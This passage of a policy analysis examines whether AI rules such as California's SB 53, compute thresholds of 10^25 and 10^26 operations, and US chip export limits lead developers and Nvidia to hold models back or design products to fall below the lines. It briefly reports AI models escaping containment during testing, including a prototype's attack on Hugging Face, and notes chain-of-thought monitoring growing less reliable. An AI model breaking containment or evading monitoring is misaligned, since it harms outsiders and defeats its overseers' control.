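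Even a broad exemption wouldn't show that the Act had caused the escapes. The Commission couldn't impose fines until 2 August 2026, after both companies' incidents. The companies might have been planning for those fines, but neither has given them as a reason for keeping a model in-house.

### Whether release rules kept models in-house

The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI (2026) says it never intended to make public, so a duty that begins at release is unlikely to have delayed it. All the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic described took place during training or testing, and none involved a finished product that a company was using internally while it put off a transparency report.

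A release rule could also cause this kind of harm by requiring more tests, since each badly contained test puts outsiders at risk. Suppose a rule doubles the number of dangerous hacking tests from 100 to 200 a year, and one test in 200 leads to a break-in. The rule then adds one break-in every two years, which might still be worth it if the tests prevent more serious attacks after release. SB 53 is unlikely to have this effect because it requires no particular test, but the calculation would matter for a law that did.

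Developers also have strong reasons of their own to hold back a model. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but tightly limited access because people might misuse its hacking ability, according to VPNCentral's *Unauthorized users reportedly accessed Anthropic’s restricted Mythos cyber model through vendor environment*. Avoiding SB 53's transparency report is a poor explanation for that decision, because giving a model to even a few outside organisations for their own use appears to count as deployment and so would still require the report.

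Limiting access didn't remove the security risk either. A small group of unauthorised users reportedly got into Mythos Preview through a supplier's systems on the day of the announcement. Anthropic said it was investigating.

OpenAI also paused some internal work on its Astra model after concluding that the model might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. The company restricted internal use too, whereas a developer avoiding release rules would be expected to keep using the model in-house.

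Sales give a company a reason to release a model quickly, but a desire for secrecy may lead it to keep its best model for its own research. If that research begins to produce better models much faster, internal use could become worth more than early sales. A small reporting duty might then lead companies to hold models back more often than in the earlier example, where sales were the only benefit at stake.

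A good test of the claim would measure how long developers use models internally before release, and whether that changed after SB 53 took effect. It would need to separate the law's effect from that of growing security concerns, which could also lengthen the wait at the same companies over the same period. Developers rarely announce when they finish training a model or start using it widely, so outsiders can't easily make the comparison. The quarterly summaries might contain some of these dates, but only state officials can read them.

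On current evidence, the escapes exposed a gap in SB 53. The law gives developers a small reason to delay release, but the companies' accounts contain no sign that any of them delayed because of it.

### Whether compliance work displaces safety research

Release rules could also raise risk by using up the time of people who would otherwise make models safer. In the 2023 story, a researcher has to fix a minor fault for a regulator while more serious dangers go unexamined. SB 53 creates less of this work than the story's licensing system, because no official has to approve a model. Developers can also put the transparency report in the system card they already publish.

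The law still adds some work, because large developers must review their frameworks every year, justify material changes and prepare the summaries for the state. No developer appears to have published how much staff time this takes or what those staff would otherwise have done.

Suppose compliance takes 4 percent of a 100-person safety team's time, or the work of four people. The company could make up much of that by hiring more staff or giving the writing to its lawyers. But if the work all falls on the ten researchers who know a new model best, each loses 40 percent of the year. Their knowledge is harder to replace, especially just before a launch. A fixed schedule would help by spreading the work out, even if the total stayed the same.

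The rule would backfire only if the lost research would have prevented more harm than the rule does. Some compliance work is also useful for safety. For example, a researcher who has to write down how the company would respond to an escaped model may discover that nobody has the authority to shut it off.

The best recent evidence of staff changing jobs comes from OpenAI, which moved people into safety work rather than out of it after the attack on Hugging Face. They went to security, safety and alignment (making models behave as their developers intend). The company also paused some of the training of its latest models, and the largest planned run of that training was still on hold in late August. The attack and concerns about Astra prompted these changes, not a new legal duty.

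Darren Kimura, the AI control executive who thought stricter rules might protect OpenAI from competitors, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that new teams, policies and review committees all "slow down development". Slower development doesn't mean less safety research, though it could seriously hurt a company. To show that safety research suffers, a critic would need to find researchers who had left useful safety projects to do compliance work. The monitoring that OpenAI wants California to require would probably take more engineering time than SB 53's reports do, but much of that time would go into catching the behaviour that led to the attack.

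## Training compute thresholds and the 10^26 line

Most of SB 53's duties apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so a developer can avoid some of them by using less compute. That would weaken the law if the smaller training run produced an equally dangerous model. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year were below that threshold.

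### How to count the operations

A language model learns from text divided into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Processing one token takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each of the model's parameters. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. The usual estimate of training compute is therefore:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Many recent models use only part of their network for each token, so N can be much smaller than the total number of parameters.

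A model with 400 billion active parameters and 40 trillion training tokens needs:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25

This training run, at about 9.6 × 10^25 operations, is 4 percent below California's line. Training on another 2 trillion tokens would bring the total to about 1.01 × 10^26. The two models would be almost identical, but only the one trained longer would count as a frontier model.

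### Where the lines are

The EU's line is ten times lower. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, whatever the developer's revenue. The European Commission can also designate a model below that line, and it can change the line as algorithms and hardware improve.

California's law covers anyone who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a model using more than 10^26 operations, according to the National Law Review, so it applies before training ends. Legislators raised the revenue threshold for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million, according to the California Assembly analysis. New York's RAISE Act uses the same compute and revenue thresholds, and Illinois's SB 315 follows the same template and appears to use them too.

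The revenue test does not cover a well-funded laboratory that trains a very powerful model and sells nothing. But few companies would turn down hundreds of millions of dollars in sales to avoid writing a safety framework.

The federal bill that Anthropic circulated in October 2026 would set the line at 10^25. David Sacks objected that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley and damage start-ups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the draft translated the company's existing proposals into legislative language (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, 2026).

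Sacks had a point about the number of companies. At the end of 2024, about 20 models appeared to be above 10^25 and none was known to be above 10^26. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models would pass 10^25 by the end of 2028. The research institute Epoch AI concluded from its own projections that regulators would have to either handle many models or keep raising the threshold.

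But better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, an ability that at first requires 10^26 operations would require less than 2 × 10^25 a year later, and less than the EU's threshold of 10^25 after about 15 months. A fixed threshold therefore covers a growing number of models that are no longer at the frontier, while dangerous abilities become possible below it.

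### Ways to add ability without adding counted compute

Training compute is a useful guide to a model's abilities only if developers can't easily get the same abilities some other way. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) examined four methods that might let a developer stay below the thresholds in the AI Act and in an executive order by President Biden that is no longer in force. California's later law closes some of the loopholes they found.

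| Method | Estimated effect | Does the EU count it? | Does California count it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | About 2 percent better performance once it reaches 14.4 percent of the original compute | Yes | Yes |
| Reusing an existing model to train another | Saves up to about 90 percent of training compute | Unclear if the existing model is below the line | Changes to an earlier model count, but the law doesn't mention the compute behind a separate "teacher" model |
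| Enlarging a trained model | Saves 20 to 76 percent | Not if both models are below the line | Probably, as a material modification |
| Using more compute to run the model | 100 to 1,000 times more can replace about 99 percent of training compute | No | No |

Fine-tuning was the simplest loophole. Suppose a developer trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and later trains it further with 5 × 10^25. Neither stage passes 10^26, but together they total 1.2 × 10^26. Biden's order didn't make clear whether to add them. The California Legislature's definition includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The EU also counts fine-tuning done before release.

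Pistillo and Villalobos recommended counting fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15 percent of the original compute. Newer methods make that exemption look too broad. Epoch AI, writing with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a model that OpenAI had trained further to reason through problems. Scores rose from 48 to 77 percent on a test of graduate-level science and from 50 to 95 percent on difficult mathematics. The extra training probably took less than 10 percent of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o, though OpenAI has not published the figure. Part of the gain came from running o1 for longer on each problem.

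Counting all compute would include this training, but it would still treat every operation as equally valuable. Total compute predicted a model's capability better when regulators first adopted it. Pretraining accounted for 90 to 99 percent of training compute when the EU drafted its Act, according to Epoch AI, and more pretraining reliably produced a more capable model.

Training compute is harder to count when developers reuse one model to train another. In distillation, a large "teacher" model is used to train a smaller "student" to imitate it. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with 3 percent of the training compute. Laws usually count only the student's training, even though much of what it learned came from the teacher. The AI Act does count the compute a developer uses to generate synthetic training data. But no one, including Epoch AI, has a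 simple way to count the other ways models are now used to train each other, such as designing exercises or grading answers.

A California company that trains a teacher model with more than 10^26 operations is already a frontier developer, so distilling that model into a student model doesn't exempt the company from the law. The student may still fall outside the duties that apply to each frontier model. The loophole is larger when the teacher belongs to another company or was trained with less compute than the threshold.

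Using more compute to run a model can make it more capable, and this is the hardest method for a training threshold to address because the extra compute is used after training. A company with millions of customers can't afford to spend 1,000 times as much on every answer, but someone planning a cyberattack may need only a few good answers. Tools can also make a model more capable without extra training. For example, Anthropic's Claude Code gives a model access to a programmer's files and software.

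If a developer escapes a threshold in one of these ways, the rule fails, but it backfires only if the method that replaces training brings dangers of its own. Extra compute at the time of use might be dangerous if a determined user can afford to get much more out of a model than safety testers could on a modest budget. Kaplan has made a related argument that limits on pretraining loss could push developers towards riskier forms of later training.

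### Why most Claude models were below the line

On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's pretraining record. Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says that most Claude models released that year used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, added that many used considerably fewer. According to a LessWrong post, backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, the figure includes training after pretraining.

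"Most" leaves room for exceptions. In a reply to the post, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more than 10^26. Nesov also lowered an earlier guess that the smaller Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26.

Kaplan credited rapid progress in algorithms. He also thought a developer might be able to stay at the frontier in future without any single training run above 10^26, even if it did not limit the speed of its research, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

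SB 53 still applies to Anthropic despite the disclosure. A company remains a frontier developer if it has trained even one model above the line, and Anthropic's revenue is far above $500 million. It must therefore have a safety framework whatever the size of its next model.

Keeping a model below 10^26 still has some legal advantages, because the transparency report and the summaries for the state cover only frontier models. Legislators deliberately excluded models below that threshold, as the California Assembly analysis notes. Anthropic could therefore have less to report about a model at 9 × 10^25 than about an equally capable one at 1.1 × 10^26.

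But developers have much stronger financial reasons to use less compute. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, which are reasonable round figures for Nvidia's H100. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $139 million. Cutting a run from 1.2 × 10^26 to 0.9 × 10^26 operations saves about $42 million. By comparison, assessing a model and writing the transparency report cost $3 million in the invented example of a release rule.

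A smaller model also costs less to run each time a customer uses it. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing power and related infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, as Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. A company with costs like that would want efficient models even without regulation.

Anthropic's lobbying is also evidence against the idea that it stays below 10^26 to avoid regulation. According to 机器之心, the company has called since June 2026 for a threshold of 10^25, which would bring many of its exempt models back under the rules. That would be an odd request from a company that wanted to benefit from the exemption. But a lower threshold might also burden Anthropic's smaller rivals, so the proposal doesn't prove good intentions.

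Efficiency is therefore the better explanation for the disclosure, which is clearer evidence of a gap in the law than of a response to it. The gap could still be serious. The LessWrong post raised the concern that international agreements to slow AI would fail if they relied on monitoring large computing clusters, because dangerous models might soon need much less compute. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities require. If Fable 5 needed 3 × 10^26 operations and newer methods are three times as efficient, another developer would still need about 10^26 operations to match it.

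### What bunching would look like

Anthropic's motives are hard to judge from the size of its models alone. A better test would look across many developers for bunching, an unusual cluster of models just on the favourable side of a threshold. If developers were avoiding SB 53, there would be unusually many models slightly below 10^26 and unusually few slightly above it. Efficient training would not produce that pattern, because it makes models smaller in general and gives developers no reason to stop at a particular number.

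The incentive to bunch just below the line would also be limited to a narrow range of planned runs. A developer planning a run of 1.05 × 10^26 operations would lose very little performance by stopping at 0.99 × 10^26. One planning 5 × 10^26 would have to give up four fifths of its compute, a much greater sacrifice than writing the report. Bunching should be clearest among companies about to cross the line for the first time, since crossing it would make the whole company a frontier developer.

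Epoch AI's large public collection of training-compute estimates is the obvious place to look for signs that developers are avoiding the threshold. Suppose ten models were trained with between 0.8 × 10^26 and 1.25 × 10^26 operations. Without avoidance, about half should be on each side of the line, and the probability of nine or more being below it by chance would be only about 1 percent. Ten models could therefore be enough for a useful test if the estimates were accurate.

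Outside estimates of training compute probably aren't accurate enough to show whether models cluster just below the 10^26 line. Companies rarely publish the necessary figures, so researchers infer compute from prices, hardware and performance. If an estimate can be wrong by a factor of two, a model that took 9 × 10^25 operations could appear anywhere from 4.5 × 10^25 to 1.8 × 10^26, and a real cluster below the line would be spread across both sides. Anthropic's disclosure suggests that the errors also skew high, because outsiders have usually overestimated the compute behind its models.

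A convincing study would need audited training compute figures from the companies. Researchers could then check whether models began to cluster just below 10^26 only after California passed SB 53, and whether a similar cluster formed just below 10^25 among developers that sell in Europe. Epoch AI has projected how many models will pass each threshold, but those projections don't test for clustering, and it isn't clear that anyone has run such a test on AI models.

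### Japanese cars that gained weight

Economists have run this test on cars and found that a threshold made some of them more dangerous. Japan's fuel-economy targets fall in steps as a car's weight rises. Suppose a car below 1,200 kilograms must travel 18 kilometres per litre of fuel, but a car at or above that weight must travel only 16 (the figures are invented). The maker of a 1,190-kilogram car that travels 17 kilometres per litre can then meet the rule either by improving the engine or by adding 10 kilograms.

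Ito and Sallee (2018) found in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* that carmakers did add weight to get easier fuel-economy targets. Cars clustered at weights just above each step where the target became easier, and customers who merely wanted larger cars would have had no reason to prefer those weights. Ito and Sallee also compared cars sold in 2008 with those sold in 2012, after a policy change introduced an incentive for cars that beat their target. They could follow particular models through redesigns, which gave better evidence that the rule had caused the extra weight than a simple count of cars at each weight.

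Extra weight makes a car more dangerous to the people it hits. In an early draft, Ito and Sallee estimated that 10 percent of vehicles bunched at the steps, and that the resulting harm to others was $1,500 for each car whose weight had changed, or $700 million a year. These figures are consistent, since dividing $700 million by $1,500 gives about 467,000 cars, close to a tenth of the roughly 5 million vehicles that Japan bought in a typical year at the time. They are draft estimates, so they are a better guide to the scale of the problem than to its exact size.

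The study answers the first three of the four questions unusually well. Carmakers had an incentive, changed their products because of it, and made those products more dangerous to other people. It is less clear whether the harm outweighed the rule's benefits, because the $700 million doesn't include any fuel the rule saved. The rule also aimed to reduce fuel use, not road deaths.

Japanese carmakers are an imperfect comparison for AI developers because they qualified for easier treatment by adding something harmful. AI developers would qualify by using less compute, which harms nobody in itself and might produce a less capable model. A closer parallel would be an AI rule that reduced a developer's duties for making its model more dangerous in some other way. Chipmakers have also designed products to fit under numerical limits, those in US export rules.

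### Thresholds as a first filter

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) recommends using compute thresholds to find models that deserve a closer look. Developers of those models might have to notify the government and evaluate them, and the results would help decide which safeguards were necessary. Supporters of compute thresholds don't usually treat them as a measure of danger.

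Compute is well suited to this first step because developers can roughly estimate it before training, auditors can check the total afterwards, and the measure is largely comparable across companies. Despite its criticisms, Epoch AI expects the most advanced abilities to keep appearing among the models trained with the most compute.

A first filter can include many harmless models without doing much damage, as long as the duty it triggers is cheap. Missing a dangerous model is a more serious problem, because nobody then has to run the tests that would reveal the danger. This favours a low line with light duties. A start-up could cheaply notify the government that it had passed 10^25, so it would have less reason to stop just short of the line. Sacks's objection would be stronger if passing 10^25 immediately brought all the duties meant for the largest companies.

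The line would also need regular revision. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and make its first recommendations by 1 January 2027. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires it to consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them, whether the test is simple and whether outsiders can verify the answer. The department can only recommend changes. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General adjust the scope by regulation, but legislators removed that power.

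If efficiency improves sixfold a year and a recommended change to the threshold takes two years to become law, the same ability may by then need only one thirty-sixth of the compute. The European Commission can act faster because it can amend the AI Act's threshold without a new law. Even frequent updates might not be enough, however. Epoch AI argues that they would work if pretraining were simply becoming more efficient, but developers are also changing their methods, and nobody yet knows how much each method contributes.

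Another option is to define frontier models by what they can do. An early draft of the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered models expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Under such a rule, a model wouldn't become exempt just because better algorithms reduced the compute needed to train it. But a developer might not know whether the law applied until it had trained and tested the model. The developer would also have a reason to use tests that missed some abilities, the same problem that arose in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. Compute thresholds do better on both points under California's criteria for the yearly review.

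Governments could instead regulate companies by their total spending on AI research. Kaplan thinks compute is still perhaps the most important resource for that research, since companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning as well as for the final training run. A trigger of $1 billion a year in compute spending would therefore cover Anthropic no matter how efficiently it trained each model or whether it split the work into smaller runs.

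This would not close the gap that Anthropic's disclosure revealed unless the company's duties also applied to its most capable models regardless of their compute. It could also miss a small company that adapts another developer's powerful model while spending very little, so regulators would still need a capability test or a separate rule for the original developer.

Newsom's November 2026 proposals could make the threshold less important. He wants the state to set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). If some standards applied to every developer, developers couldn't avoid them by training smaller models. But small companies would also have to meet them, and the cost would depend on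 how much testing California required of developers whose models posed little danger.

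## Chips built to fall below US export limits

Nvidia makes the chips that most companies use to train their AI models. After the United States restricted exports of the best ones to China in October 2022, Nvidia designed weaker versions that it could still sell there without a licence. It did so again when the limits changed a year later. This is the clearest observed case in AI of a company designing products to fit under a regulatory threshold. There is no good evidence that AI developers trim their training runs to stay below the threshold of 10^26 operations.

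The export limits are not AI safety rules, though their aims partly overlap. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) wanted to keep China from using advanced chips for nuclear weapons, military planning and surveillance. People who work on AI safety also worry about models that help build weapons. But the limits don't address accidents or loss of control over a model, and they restrict careful Chinese developers as much as careless ones.

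### From the A800 to the H20

The 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and also had a processing score of at least 4,800. The score is the number of operations the chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For example, a chip that does 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second scores 4,800.

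Nvidia could therefore keep a chip's processing speed as high as it liked if it slowed the connections between chips. The H800, its substitute for the H100, exchanges data with other chips at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900 (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*). It is also slower at 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for scientific simulations but much less for training AI. The A800 was a similar substitute for the older A100. China had provided as much as a quarter of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, according to Fortune (2024), so the company had far more to gain from a redesign than an AI developer has from avoiding a transparency report.

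In October 2023 the government dropped the condition on bandwidth. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) announced that a chip would need a licence if it exceeded either the old processing limit or a new limit on performance density, which is the processing score divided by the chip's area. Without the density limit, Nvidia could have sold smaller chips that each scored below the processing limit of 4,800, and customers could have made up the difference by buying more of them. In a regulatory filing, Nvidia listed the A800 and the H800 among the chips that now needed a licence.

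The new rule also covered some chips that scored well below 4,800. According to Export Compliance Daily, a chip with a score of 2,400 was covered if its density was at least 1.6. This time Nvidia had to reduce processing speed, and it produced the H20, which kept fast connections to memory and to other chips.

| Chip | Limits it was designed for | What Nvidia cut | What Nvidia kept |
|---|---|---|---|
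| A800 | October 2022 | Chip-to-chip bandwidth | Processing speed |
| H800 | October 2022 | Chip-to-chip bandwidth (900 to 400 gigabytes a second) and 64-bit arithmetic | Processing speed at the lower precision used for AI |
| H20 | October 2023 | Processing speed | Memory and chip-to-chip bandwidth |

The cut made the H20 a poor chip for training large models, but the chip remained useful for running them. To write each new word, a model fetches a lot of stored data and does relatively little arithmetic with it. Zhao and colleagues say that memory bandwidth is then the main bottleneck, and the 2023 limits didn't restrict it.

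### Licences in 2025 and 2026

The government closed that loophole in April 2025 by requiring Nvidia to get a licence to sell the H20 in China. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, chip-to-chip bandwidth or a combination of the two, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia writes off $5.5 billion in GPUs*. Nvidia (2025) reported $4.6 billion in H20 sales that quarter, about a tenth of its revenue, and a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use.

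Three months later the Trump administration changed its mind and assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. A later arrangement also allowed sales of the H200, one of Nvidia's most powerful chips. Nvidia sent the chips through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 percent tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

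Few H200 chips reached China. In July 2026 a senior Commerce Department official told Congress that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By then China was also restricting imports. ByteDance and Tencent received their first H200s in August under Chinese licences that officials granted case by case (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that on 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's acting chief executive, said the company would stop selling the H200 in China, even though it still had American approval.

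Chinese companies could also use restricted chips by renting time on them in other countries. The United States closed that route in 2026 as well, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*.

### What DeepSeek trained on the H800

Nvidia's redesigns answer the first two of the four questions, which are about incentive and behaviour. But like any evasion, the redesigns could at most cancel the rule's benefit, because without the rule Chinese developers could have bought the H100, a better chip.

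The H800 cancelled some of that benefit. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, and DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the results as comparable to those of leading American models of the time, including GPT-4o. The training took 2.788 million chip-hours, which would cost $5.576 million at a rental price of $2 an hour, excluding earlier research and experiments. By the usual formula, V3's pretraining took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

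The slower connections did cause DeepSeek trouble. V3 is divided into many small networks called experts, and each token goes to only a few of them. The experts sit on different chips, so the chips constantly have to send each other data. DeepSeek's engineers dealt with this in several ways:

- They avoided a common method of splitting each layer of the model across chips, because it needs fast connections.
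- They let each token use experts on at most four machines. Data crosses the slow network between machines once for each machine, and the faster links inside the machine pass it on. A token whose eight experts were on eight machines would have needed twice as many crossings.
- They scheduled the work so that chips calculated and sent data at the same time. Otherwise, communication would have taken about as long as calculation.

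Even so, DeepSeek had to reserve 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip, or about 15 percent, for communication. A developer with H100s would have faced some of the same delays, because the slowest links were those between machines, at about 50 gigabytes a second, and Nvidia hadn't slowed them to make the H800. The 15 percent therefore doesn't measure the export rule's effect. Nobody has published a comparison in which the same model was trained on both chips, so the loss from the H800's reduced bandwidth is unknown.

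The limit on the number of chips may have mattered more. DeepSeek's network design could in theory connect 16,384 chips, but Zhao and colleagues say that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the cluster to just over 2,000. Pretraining V3 took 54 days. With eight times as many chips working equally well, DeepSeek could have finished in about a week or trained a much larger model in the same 54 days.

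### Whether the limits made Chinese AI stronger

A more serious objection to the limits is that they pushed Chinese developers to get more out of less computing power and gave them a reason to build their own chips. If so, the limits could have left China with more capable AI, outside American control, than it would have had otherwise. A member of Congress raised part of this objection in comments on the 2022 rule, passing on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace American ones. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security replied that it shared concerns about putting American companies at a disadvantage.

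DeepSeek's papers provide direct evidence for the part about efficiency. Zhao and colleagues say they designed V3 around the H800's weaknesses, and the four-machine limit is a clear example. But most of V3's savings have little to do with bandwidth. They are in computation and memory, and the H800 had lost neither AI processing speed nor memory. Training V3 takes about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, mainly because V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time. V3 also needs about a seventh as much memory per token as the Llama model to keep track of a conversation.

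A shortage of chips would still make those savings more valuable, so they could be an indirect result of the limits. But DeepSeek had other reasons to want the savings. Zhao and colleagues stress that giant clusters cost too much for small teams, and say that the French company Mistral faces the same barrier. The basic method of using a few experts at a time also predates the limits. DeepSeek's report compares its version with GShard, from 2021. And Anthropic, which can buy Nvidia's best chips, has pursued efficiency too, as its small training runs show.

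The limits would have strengthened a developer like DeepSeek only if the extra efficiency outweighed the missing chips. If DeepSeek would otherwise have bought enough chips to fill its network, it had an eighth of the chips it would have had, and needed to become eight times as efficient to make up the difference. At the sixfold yearly improvement that Ho and colleagues estimate for the field, that is about 14 months of progress on top of what DeepSeek would have made anyway. DeepSeek might never have bought that many chips, in which case a smaller gain would have been enough.

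The net effect of the export limits could be worse for the world as a whole, because DeepSeek publishes its methods and much of its code. Laboratories with far more chips can use the same methods to save computing power. The limits may have sped up AI everywhere if they led to methods that nobody would otherwise have found so soon. But it is hard to tell how much sooner DeepSeek found them because of the limits, or whether others were about to find them.

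The evidence on Chinese chips is mixed. Fortune reported in April 2026 that DeepSeek had trained its V4 model on Huawei's Ascend processors, while ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* said that it was still trained on Nvidia's. Quartz (2026) reported that Huawei acknowledged its chips had played a role, but that the split between Huawei and Nvidia chips is unknown. Researchers have since used Ascend chips for the later stages of training V4 models (*SLAI T-Rex*, 2026). But the chips are harder to use than Nvidia's. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) found that a popular program for running models supports only some of its usual features on Ascend, and that the supported features vary between versions.

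James reports that domestic chips now dominate the Chinese market. American limits gave Chinese customers a strong reason to switch, but China's own import licences have also held back Nvidia's sales, even when Washington allowed them. China may have adopted that policy partly because American supply had become unreliable, which would make the limits an indirect cause of those lost sales too. But the 2022 rule also restricted the equipment China needs to make advanced chips, so it slowed the domestic industry even as it gave that industry customers.

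Chinese developers still don't have enough computing power. DeepSeek warned that it might be unable to serve V4 quickly until Huawei shipped new systems in the second half of 2026, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek Drops Cheaper V4 AI as Huawei Jumps In*. Fortune described the gap between DeepSeek and the leading American models as increasingly narrow but said constraints still held China back. In December 2026, the best Chinese open-weight models were some months behind the strongest American ones.

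Nobody knows what the gap would have been without the limits, so a lead of a few months doesn't show whether they slowed China by a year, did nothing or helped it catch up. Even if the limits made China's AI industry more capable, they may not have made it more dangerous. That depends on how carefully its developers test and secure their models, which the chip limits don't regulate.

### How quickly Nvidia and the government responded

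Nvidia took about four months to get around the second set of limits, which the government announced on 17 October 2023. On 21 February 2024 Kress, then Nvidia's chief financial officer, said the company had started shipping alternative chips that needed no licence, according to South China Morning Post's *Tech war*. The government was slower, taking just over a year to replace the first limits and almost 18 months from announcing the second set to require a licence for the H20.

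The first limits were easy to avoid because a chip needed a licence only if it reached both, so Nvidia could stay under the one that mattered less to buyers. The 2023 rule removed that choice. The next redesign had to reduce processing speed, which buyers valued more, although Nvidia still found a specification that the rule did not cover.

Consulting chipmakers first might have revealed these openings, and several companies complained that the bureau had consulted too little. The bureau had consulted its technical advisers, but it issued the 2022 rule before asking for public comments. It argued that even a six-month delay before the rule took effect would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment and parts. It later revised the rule using the comments.

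The 2023 rule also let officials catch the next redesign sooner, by requiring exporters to notify the government before selling China certain chips just below the main limits. Officials then had 25 days to decide whether a sale needed a licence. The government could impose the 2025 licence requirement for the H20 even faster, because it only had to inform Nvidia directly instead of first publishing a new formula. That requirement left Nvidia with billions of dollars' worth of chips designed to comply with the published limits. A company that expects this to happen again has less reason to design its next chip to fall just below them.

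## A proposed limit on pretraining loss

Chip limits and compute thresholds apply to the inputs to training, and better algorithms let developers build more capable models with the same inputs. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits on how well a model predicts text, which is a result of training rather than an input. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in December that such a limit could push laboratories towards a riskier kind of training. No laboratory has adopted such a limit and no law imposes one, so the evidence concerns only the incentives it would create.

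### Loss and reinforcement learning

A language model begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Pretraining loss is a measure of how badly it does this on text it hasn't seen. For each token, researchers take the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms:

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T) / T

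Suppose a model gives the three tokens in a passage probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. Their losses are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, which average 0.77. A perfect predictor would score zero. Researchers often report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. Here it is about 2.2, so the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.2 equally likely tokens.

Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts tasks such as fixing a program, a grader scores the results, and training makes the behavior in high-scoring attempts more likely. Researchers measure pretraining loss before this stage, so it doesn't reflect anything the model learns during it.

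### Pachocki's proposal

On 22 November, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's losses in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and argued that developers should use this measure to set shared safety standards. He proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Developers would commit not to cross the first limit until they reached a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI, and further limits would follow.

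His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which developers read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. An earlier essay, *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), reported that this method was becoming less reliable. One reason is that better pretraining makes models much smarter even without written reasoning. A limit on pretraining would therefore slow one of the trends that weaken monitoring.

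Pachocki expects new "transformative capabilities" when loss (the logarithm of perplexity) falls to between 0.68 and 0.7, but he doesn't know what they will be. OpenAI's unreleased November model had a loss of 0.732, according to 机器之心. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's loss has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast as before. At that rate, it would fall from 0.732 to 0.7 in about eleven weeks and to 0.68 in four months.

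The proposal is still preliminary. Davidmanheim reports that three OpenAI employees quickly said the company wasn't making a specific proposal. Pachocki's post doesn't specify who would judge whether a laboratory has crossed a limit.

### Why a low loss can be misleading

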